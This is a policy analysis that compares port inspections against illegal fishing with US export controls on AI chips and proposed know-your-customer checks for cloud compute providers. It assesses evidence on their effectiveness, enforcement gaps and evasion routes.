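*IUU safe havens or PSMA ports* (Hosch, Miller and colleagues, 2023) uses 2020 tracking data to give 140 countries two risk scores, each from 1 (low) to 5 (high). One score covers the country, including its level of corruption and its record of following regional fishing rules. The other covers the foreign vessels that visit, and rises, for example, if many of them fly flags of convenience or appear on lists of known offenders.

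The averages below leave treaty membership out of the country score, since including it would have made members look better automatically.

| Average risk score | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Members: the country itself | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Non-members: the country itself | 2.28 | 2.27 |
| Members: visiting vessels | 2.45 | 2.46 |
| Non-members: visiting vessels | 2.52 | 2.66 |

Hosch and colleagues conclude that higher-risk fleets were diverting to countries outside the treaty. They also found that non-members with weaker controls tended to attract riskier vessels. They found no significant link between weaker controls and riskier vessels among members, and took this as a sign that membership itself deters risky operators.

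The evidence for diversion is only suggestive. If risky boats had switched from members' ports to non-members' ports, the risk score for vessels visiting members should have fallen, but it stayed almost level. The pandemic also disrupted traffic in 2020.

Roughly a dozen countries joined the treaty between the two years, so the groups also changed. If these countries had unusually safe visitors, their departure would have raised the average for non-members. This probably explains only part of the increase, because explaining all of it would require the new members to have had an average visitor score of about 1.9, and even the best region, Europe, averaged 2.34.

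Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger Port Controls Do Not Hurt Revenue, Study Shows* (2024) found that tighter port controls were not driving vessels away. A port could keep nearly all of its business and still lose the few operators with something to hide. That would be good for the port, but it would not protect fish if those operators landed their catch elsewhere.

Many members were not fully applying the rules. Of the 85 member countries in the 2020 data, counting EU states separately, only 32 had designated their ports and sent FAO the list by the start of that year. Some of the richest of these countries were among the worst at making foreign boats use the designated ports. In Belgium, only 2 of 147 visits by vessels from outside the EU were to a designated port, compared with 269 of 275 in the neighboring Netherlands. The share of visits to designated ports was below half in Denmark and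 Japan. In Ghana and the Seychelles, every recorded foreign visit was to a designated port.

Some of the other visits may have been legitimate, because the researchers counted every visit regardless of purpose, including those by boats sheltering from a storm rather than unloading fish. Such visits could hardly explain the contrast between Belgium and the Netherlands.

Richer countries had somewhat lower risk scores overall, but in the Near East they had higher ones. Corruption predicted risk better than income did, but neither explained much of the variation.

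Pew's 2026 brief updates the scores with data from 2023. The average overall score fell about 6%, from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25. Risk was lower for members, but it had fallen for non-members too, perhaps because more regional fishing bodies had adopted their own port controls. If boats were diverting to non-members in 2020, the diversion does not seem to have kept growing.

However, some of the improvement comes from how the index is calculated, because joining the treaty lowers a country's score even if nothing changes in its ports. Membership rose from about 53% of the countries scored in 2017 to 70% of coastal states in 2023. If the index kept the same weights, this rise alone would account for nearly half of the fall in the average country score and more than a quarter of the fall in the overall score.

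The researchers also flagged two probable errors in the underlying data. One vessel was recorded as visiting Dubai 677 times in 2023, and another as being 1,022 meters long. A few such vessels should have little effect on a global average, but they can badly distort a single port's ranking.

### Has illegal fishing fallen?

None of these studies measured a fall in the illegal catch. Hosch and colleagues warn that their scores cannot show how much illegal fish anyone lands. Selig and her colleagues estimated where vessels landed fish but did not establish which fish were illegal.

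Nobody has a reliable baseline for judging whether a treaty has reduced illegal fishing. Pew says that experts believe at least one in five wild-caught ocean fish is landed illegally, while Global Fishing Watch says illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing accounts for as much as 20% of the world's seafood catch. A fifth is therefore the minimum in one estimate and the maximum in the other. Estimates this imprecise would not reveal a reduction of a tenth in illegal fishing.

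FAO's review doesn't settle the matter either. It relies on a questionnaire in which member countries assess the treaty's effectiveness (FAO, 2025). Governments know things about their ports that satellites cannot show, but they have a reason to describe their own work favorably.

More direct evidence comes from the Southern Ocean, where *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* reports that estimated illegal fishing fell substantially between 1995 and 2009. But the decline came before the treaty took effect, and patrols at sea and the depletion of some stocks also pushed boats out of particular waters. The decline shows that enforcement can work against mobile fleets, but not how much port inspections would achieve alone.

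The treaty has probably made illegal fishing harder, because operators now have fewer places to land fish without a foreign-vessel check and may have to burn more fuel to reach those places. It is still unknown how many operators have given up and how many have found another route.

### What makes a port an effective gate

Port control is strong mainly because fishing companies can't avoid ports. A company can choose its flag and its fishing ground, and often its port, but it can't make money from fish that never reach land. Vessels can still land fish without being inspected, however. The treaty's main duties apply only to foreign vessels, which made just 2.65% of recorded port visits in 2023. Some of the other visits were by small boats that never leave their own coast. But a large domestic vessel returning from the high seas can do as much damage as a foreign one, and Pew finds that governments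 have largely neglected their duty to control such vessels as effectively.

Inspectors can also open the hold, weigh the fish, identify the species and compare all of it with the logbook, whereas a company that rents out computing power has no cargo to open. Inspectors can stop a suspect catch before the owner gets paid for it. But a legally caught toothfish looks the same as an illegally caught one, so to find out where a fish came from, inspectors have to rely on licenses, tracking data and records from other countries, and a crew may have switched off the tracker while fishing. Inspection is therefore better at detecting a forbidden species or a false weight than at proving that a boat fished in the wrong place.

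Ports are also few enough to staff. An EU list from February 2020 named 137 ports in 20 countries for vessels from outside the EU, with only two each in Belgium and Ireland. A country that limits foreign boats to a few ports can put its trained inspectors there instead of spreading them along the coast. FAO trained eleven inspectors in Senegal in October 2026. Dakar, the country's main port, received 688 foreign fishing vessels in 2023, or about two a day, so even a small group could make a difference there. But the advantage disappears if foreign boats can land elsewhere, as nearly all of them did in Belgium.

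The treaty also needs members nearly everywhere a boat could reach. If a vessel is carrying $1 million worth of illegal fish and the nearest port that will not check it is $50,000 of fuel away, the captain will probably make the trip. Each country that joins may lengthen that trip, but it also makes the remaining non-members more valuable to anyone avoiding inspection, and one of them might welcome the business. Once the fish has been landed there, it can continue by container ship, and the treaty generally exempts container ships carrying fish that has already been landed.

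Until recently, the widest gap in membership was in the Near East, where only three of 15 countries had joined by mid-2022. Saudi Arabia joined in 2025. Such a gap matters more for frozen tuna, which can survive a long detour to a port in a non-member country, than for fresh fish, which will spoil.

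## Controlling chips at export and import

Most advanced chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data center, so a government that licenses exports can demand to know what the chips are, where they are going and who is buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the most important licensing system. Its rules cover nearly all of the leading AI chips, including many that never enter the United States.

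### From classification to delivery

An exporter starts by classifying the chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The newer B200 scores about 36,000, according to National Law Review (2026). Both scores are far above 4,800, the threshold for the strictest category of data center chips. A server that contains such a chip generally needs the same license as the chip.

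The exporter then looks up the destination. The table shows how BIS reviews applications under the rule it issued in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

| Destination | How BIS treats an application |
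|---|---|
| China and Macau, for certain less powerful chips | Case by case |
| Macau and Group D:5, for everything else | Refuses unless the applicant makes a strong case |
| Most other countries on US security lists, and the United Arab Emirates | Approves unless there is a reason not to |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case by case |
| Most US allies | No license needed for the destination |

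The ultimate-parent test also applies, so a Chinese-owned buyer needs a license even in Singapore or Malaysia (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). Some companies may have overlooked this after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that would have required licenses almost worldwide. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese companies then bought Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. A year after the announcement, BIS issued guidance clarifying that the ultimate-parent test had applied since 2023.

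Sales to China itself can involve a physical check. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) opened case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the country, which is the closest that chip licensing comes to inspecting cargo. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200, so few chips may now go through that review.

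Controls at American ports alone would miss most of the trade, because TSMC makes the most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan. The United States therefore applies a foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to goods that foreign companies make with certain US technology. A covered chip stays under US control after a foreign company builds it into a server. A sale from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center can need a US license even though neither company is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut off a foreign company's supply of US-controlled goods if the company violates these controls.

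The controls also apply before a chip is made. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from a contract factory is a restricted data center chip unless the factory can show otherwise or the designer has approval. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show otherwise, so that a Chinese designer cannot easily have its own AI chip made abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also disrupts designers headquartered in Israel, which can no longer use one of the routes to authorization and will have trouble immediately unless they already have approval.

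Customs officers in the exporting country can compare a shipment with its license, but those in the importing country have no general duty to enforce US law. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his government does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it acts against companies that break Singaporean law or use the country to get around such controls. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Comparing the import disclosures with US export records could reveal chips missing from the US records.

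After delivery, US officials can visit the site to confirm that the chips are there. They need the host government's cooperation, and Wong said that Singapore could arrange such checks.

### Licenses for five more countries

Before November 2026, a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil with no parent company in a restricted country could generally import advanced chips without a US license. Now anyone who ships them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, needs a license. When deciding whether to grant one, BIS considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with American investigators.

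Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this license. Instead, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without waiting for a licensing decision, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. BIS probably trusts American owners more because it can punish them more easily. An American owner still needs a license under the rule's separate section on remote access if it knows that the data center will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

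BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the choice of countries by an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning that chips might go on to users who could not get a license. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence of this risk. The four Southeast Asian countries were presumably chosen because of their heavy imports. National Law Review says they were regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, well above what their economies would suggest. That doesn't explain the choice of Brazil, and heavy imports don't prove diversion in Southeast Asia, where Chinese developers were legally renting much of the computing.

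Singapore's trade figures show how hard such evidence is to interpret. The country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. According to Wong, most of the chips that Nvidia records as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. A company can buy chips through its Singapore office for a data center in Texas, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure smuggling, but it does mean that sales records are a poor guide to where chips are. A license that names the final destination and user should be a better guide, if the applicant tells the truth.

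Illegal trade can shift to a country outside the five on the list, just as it can shift to ports in countries that haven't joined a port treaty. BIS can extend the list, and it has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. Those threats may achieve more than the licenses. Within days, Malaysia's trade minister told data centers to comply, and Singapore began talks with Washington on keeping access for legitimate users.

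The licenses will also slow some lawful projects. Indonesia imported $3.3 billion worth of semiconductors of all kinds in the first seven months of 2026, 21.8% more than a year earlier. An adviser quoted in The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) expects Nvidia to become more cautious about selling to the region, at least in the short term. It is too early to know how many licenses BIS will grant or how long its decisions will take.

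### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China without a license. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

ChinaTalk's figures give a rough ceiling on the amount of smuggled computing power. Subtracting China's legal purchases of foreign chips from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country leaves about 1.3 million, which must be either Chinese-made or smuggled. Huawei and other Chinese firms made a substantial part of that, so the smuggled part should be well below 1.3 million. This ceiling depends on ChinaTalk's estimates, which are very uncertain.

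Court cases provide firmer numbers, but only for the smugglers whom investigators found. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people in connection with about $2.5 billion in server sales. Those charges are unproven, and the sum may include servers that never reached China.

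At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the first case involved about 4,000 chips and the second at most 62,500. Together, that is less than half of CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone. If that median is about right, most smuggled chips have not been part of a major prosecution. If the true number is near the bottom of CNAS's range, the authorities may have caught a large share.

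A visit to a data center may not settle suspicions about a company's chips, as the case of Megaspeed suggests. Singapore's police and customs began investigating this Singapore-based cloud company and several others in February 2025 over possible false declarations. Megaspeed had an on-site check that June to verify chips after shipment, but it was still under suspicion in November 2026. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that the company had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to go to China, but this remains unproven.

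Basic facts about the investigation are in dispute. The Straits Times reported that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips. The police replied that the FBI had asked them to investigate but that they had not yet searched anything.

BIS has few people for this work. CNAS reported in 2025 that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer cannot regularly visit data centers in a dozen countries, though host governments can lend their own staff. Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. That budget also has to pay for licensing and for controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. The $44 million increase would buy fewer than 1,500 AI chips at $30,000 each.

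### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let BIS or a manufacturer check on chips without sending anyone. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the time that this takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometers away. A more cautious calculation uses the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and gives 1,200 kilometers. Both limits rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. Each measurement places the chip within a circle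 around the server, so with servers in several cities, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

Timing a chip's reply to a server can prove that the chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a busy network can also slow the reply. Each chip also needs a secret digital key that other machines cannot copy, so that the server can confirm the reply came from the right chip. A smuggled chip may never reply, but investigators could still identify which sale to look into if someone has recorded which chip went to which buyer.

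The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals of the kind just described. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defense bill. Eastland writes that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to keep it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, and it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

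The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not answer a request for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence for it.

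Nvidia's products suggest that he is right about the basic technology. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including where they are. This can help an honest company keep track of its machines, but a dishonest one can choose not to install it. Nvidia has not publicly shown that it can make such checks both compulsory and hard to fool.

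Another objection is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

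The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weak support for it. Those sales were in China, where the US government already blocks Nvidia's best chips, so they are little evidence of whether a buyer in Brazil would switch suppliers over a location check. That buyer would also struggle to find an equally good chip outside American control, because TSMC makes nearly all of them, though this could change if Chinese factories catch up.

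Some critics think the act requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several security mechanisms, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as they are at nuclear sites, because an operator that knows the date can move the evidence first. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements, which would apply only to chips exported or transferred after that, so chips already abroad would be exempt unless they were later transferred.

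### One check, then years of use

Even a perfect license system would check most chips only once, at export. A chip that works for five years could then take part in twenty successive 90-day training runs, each for a different customer. A fishing boat that lands its catch every month would pass through a port sixty times in those five years, so an inspector who missed one illegal catch could still find the next.

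The fishing company also gets paid only after the port check. A chip, by contrast, does all of its useful work after it crosses the border, and the results leave the data center as files that no customs officer sees.

US law also restricts some of what an owner can do with a chip after export. Sending it on to another country, or transferring it within the same one, may require a new license. Renting it out changes neither the owner nor the location, which is why BIS could for years treat rented computing as outside its rules while requiring a license to ship the same chip.

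Governments also find it hard to restrict chips that have already been exported. When BIS issued its guidance in May 2026 on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, it told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had. It made this allowance "until further notice" (BIS 2026), so it kept the option of acting later. But switching off a working data center would hurt all its customers, and the operator may have bought the chips in good faith, so governments will usually find it easier to refuse the next shipment.

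Chips that are already in a country when a licensing rule takes effect matter less if the stock is growing quickly. If the country's compute doubles every year and nobody retires old chips, machines that arrived after the rule make up half of total compute after one year and three-quarters after two. If compute grows by only 10% a year, they make up 9% after one year and 17% after two. If a government waits until growth slows, most of the chips it cares about will therefore already be out of reach of a license.

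Location checks would replace the single inspection with repeated ones, which would help against smuggling but would not show who is using the chips. A chip in Johor sends back the same reply at the same speed whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI developer, and only the company that rents it out can know which.

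## Know-your-customer checks by compute providers

A compute provider knows which account is using its chips, because it bills that account. It may not know who controls the company behind the account or what the chips are computing. A know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would require providers to check their customers and watch for signs of a large training run. A government could then learn of such a run, or stop it, without visiting the data center.

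Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for checks of this kind in 2023. Later that year, Egan and Heim turned the idea into a detailed proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), partly modeled on the checks banks carry out. The US government has so far acted on only parts of it.

### From sign-up to refusal

The scheme would apply only to customers whose total compute reached a threshold, so someone who wanted a few chips could sign up as before. Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and revising it regularly.

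A bigger customer would give the provider its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who control it in practice or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries and sanctions lists. It would also ask, in general terms, what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to rent any of it to others.

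Once work began, the provider would keep a running total of the operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks in time. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut it off. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer rents 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. The warnings would come on days 145 and 232, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 290. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the threshold in 29 days.

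Few of these customers should surprise providers, because orders for thousands of chips usually go through a sales team, and Egan and Heim expect most customers to end up either far below the threshold or well above it. However, some customers would cross the threshold without training a model that large, because their total compute use also includes experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that experiments may bring a developer's total to two to four times what the final training run needs.

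The provider would keep records of whom it accepted and refused, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include owners with strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than the best current models need.

Know-your-customer checks only let a compute provider identify which customers another law covers and give it a chance to refuse them. The limit on training has to come from that other law, such as an export control or a safety rule that requires developers to take certain precautions.

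### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme in which identity checks are one part of a provider's work. Providers would have four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, machines and networks to prevent theft of customers' models. Heim and colleagues think good current practice stops most opportunistic thieves, but not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider records who used how much compute. Providers already keep much of this information for billing, and investigators could use it after an accident.

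Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to check the customer's claims. A developer might claim to be training several small models when it is training one large model that it should have reported. Finally, a provider acting as an enforcer slows, suspends or ends a customer's access. It might refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

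Heim and colleagues treat verification and enforcement separately because one does not always lead to the other. For example, a provider may have to cut off a customer because of something the police discovered, while a violation the provider discovers may call for a fine rather than a cutoff.

Customers want good security from their provider and often pay extra for it. They have less reason to welcome verification and enforcement, which the scheme depends on most.

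### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues looked at what providers already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
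| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and the model itself | No | Providers generally cannot inspect it |

Billing records are the most reliable of these. A provider can use the chip-hours billed to calculate the maximum size of any training run. Because the chips may have stood idle or run many small jobs, the provider can use billing records to rule out a training run above the threshold on those machines, but not to confirm one.

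The ceiling also depends on sensible assumptions about chip speed. Heim and colleagues say that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s working at 34% of their top speed. That chip count seems too high, because at the H100's standard 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, the same assumptions give about 38,000. A regulator that told providers to look out for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some of the runs it wanted to find.

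A provider can see little of a customer's purpose, because a cluster can be equally busy whether it is training a model to design medicines or to break into computer networks. A provider may also fail to identify who controls a subsidiary. A company in Singapore can have a real office, local directors and a local bank account while taking orders from a parent company that is not named in any document it gives the provider. Tan notes that customers can hide their internet addresses with a VPN. AI tools have also made it easier to forge identity documents.

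Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Renting the chips was legal, so the case shows little about what Amazon could have found if the law had required it to check.

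Some providers also sell confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep a customer's work secret even from the provider. Heim and colleagues hope it could also make checking easier. For example, a developer could use it to prove, without revealing its model, that it had run a certain safety test. But nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

### Telling training from other work

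In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have a recognizable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips staying steadily busy, exchanging data in regular ways, and sending little traffic to the internet. A cluster answering users' questions would have more outside traffic, and its workload would rise and fall with demand. Six commercial providers told them that companies often already collect measurements of chip activity and network traffic to improve their services.

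The best test they cite used data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. In 2022, researchers trained software on the data to tell ten model designs apart, and the software was right 95% of the time. The result is encouraging, but telling a frontier training run from other heavy use is a different task. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, with standard software, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

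Software that classifies 95% of computing jobs correctly may still not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that it should report, and its software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. The software would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alerts would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what each large job is for, then using the software to check the declarations. If a declaration didn't match the software's classification, the provider could question the customer before reporting anything to the government.

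A customer can also disguise a training run, for example by using less efficient methods. Like training abroad, this costs money, so a developer may find it worthwhile to avoid a ban but not to avoid a reporting duty. The added cost is therefore least likely to stop the developers most determined to hide.

This evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and training has changed since. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score best. Producing those answers is inference, so software that looks for the old pattern could misclassify part of a training run as ordinary use.

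### The January 2024 proposal

The US government first sought customer checks by cloud providers to counter foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers to steal data and spy. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules making cloud providers identify their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI called for reports on training runs and a similar identification duty for foreign resellers. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Its main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also lets a president freeze foreign assets.

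Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the proposed duties, which covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it covered small web servers as well as AI clusters.

Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers and their beneficial owners. It would have had to verify foreign customers before opening their accounts, collect details such as their source of payment and internet addresses, and keep these records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account. It would also have had to tell the department each year how many customers it had been unable to verify. American customers would not have needed this verification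 unless a foreign owner joined the account or they resold part of it to a foreigner.

A provider would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, even if the customer changed its plans after signing the contract. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability of such training. A provider that honestly failed to notice a training run would probably not have had to report it, but deliberately avoiding the information would not have removed the duty.

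Under the proposal, foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed their own customer identification programs. American providers would have had to ensure that resellers had these programs, send the department a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request, and drop resellers that did not comply. This would have let the department reach customers in countries where it had no inspectors, but only by relying on providers to police companies that brought them business. The proposal did not cover foreign companies that rented out their own chips, the usual source of computing for ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia.

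Under the proposal, the department could have restricted or banned service to a foreign customer, or to a whole country, over malicious cyber activity. But Heim and colleagues point out that it could not have made a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. The proposal also did not address risky training by American developers.

Industry groups objected to the proposal's breadth. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the definition of covered services made no sense and that the standards for an identification program were too vague. It also said the definition of a provider ignored which companies can get information about customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to study the cost to small businesses and warned against making American companies less competitive. It wanted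 separate rules for cybersecurity and AI. Both groups favored programs that look for signs of abuse instead of collecting identity documents, and the proposal let the department exempt providers whose abuse-detection programs were good enough.

The checks also raised privacy problems, especially in Europe. The EU's highest court had struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expected similar disputes over American demands for information on European customers. Customers who disliked the checks could also move to a foreign provider.

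In Issues in Science and Technology, a fellow at the think tank CNAS responds to the charge of mass surveillance that KYC checks would not show the government the private content of anyone's work, and that banks already do something similar. This is a good answer, but it doesn't resolve a conflict with European data law. Egan and Heim respond to concerns about cost by saying that their threshold would affect only a few customers and a few large providers. The industry's objections are therefore stronger against the department's proposal, which covered every foreign account, than against Egan and Heim's.

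On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the training reports and the resellers' duties. The older order remained in force, and a White House (2026) notice extended the national emergency it relies on beyond 1 April 2026. The department could therefore still require providers to identify foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The CNAS fellow wrote in spring 2026 that providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

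The government turned to export law instead. In May 2025, BIS told companies that supply chips to cloud providers to treat AI training for Chinese-headquartered customers as a red flag, because it might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of a data center's know-your-customer checks, according to National Law Review. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House has passed, would let BIS regulate the rental of cloud computing itself.

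### Ways around the checks

A developer that owns its chips, as Google does, has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own customer and add government inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They admit it would have an unusually strong reason to file false reports. They have the same worry about Microsoft and OpenAI, and about Amazon and Anthropic, because each provider has close financial ties to the developer. Enforcement in these cases would depend mostly on the inspections. Inspections could succeed at home, where the largest data centers are few and easy to find, but inspecting a data center abroad would require the host government's help.

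Developers can also look for a provider in a country with no KYC rules. Defenders of the scheme reply that American companies dominate the market, and that the United States could refuse to supply chips to countries that did not adopt similar checks. This threat is serious while the best chips need American approval, but it does little about chips a country already has. Foreign data centers might also switch to Chinese chips, but Tan finds that China currently has few to export.

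Ownership checks can miss affiliates. If five cooperating investors each hold 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% threshold, and the provider has to work out who controls the company in practice. Egan and Heim expect ownership disclosure laws and government spot checks to help. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could commission intelligence reports on their riskiest customers. This effort is reasonable for a customer that orders 50,000 chips but harder to justify for one that orders 2,000.

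An independent company can also train a model for someone else under contract, in which case there is no hidden owner to find. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule covers customers that train models for companies in restricted countries, but the provider still has to learn that the contract exists.

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can split its training between providers, for example by training at one for a month, then copying the unfinished model to another and continuing there. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is slightly above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to train a next-generation model while staying below the threshold at each. This argument is weaker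 for smaller increases in compute. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a run the size of Grok 4's would need only six providers, and a run of 1.5×10^26 would need two.

Providers could also watch how fast a customer uses compute. Someone who rents 50,000 H100s for a month uses only about half of a 10^26 threshold, but few customers other than frontier developers need so many linked chips at once. Another option is to compare customer lists using private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. Competition law may restrict such sharing, though Egan and Heim note that US officials have accepted it for cybersecurity threats. The comparison would also miss a developer that uses a different company name at each provider, unless identity checks have already uncovered the common owner.

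Finally, a provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse. It already has reasons to check that a large customer is real and can pay, but a company acting for a banned developer may pay reliably. If 30% of the $43.2 million price of the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example is profit, the provider makes about $13 million. A $100 million fine outweighs that profit only if the chance of getting caught is above 13%.

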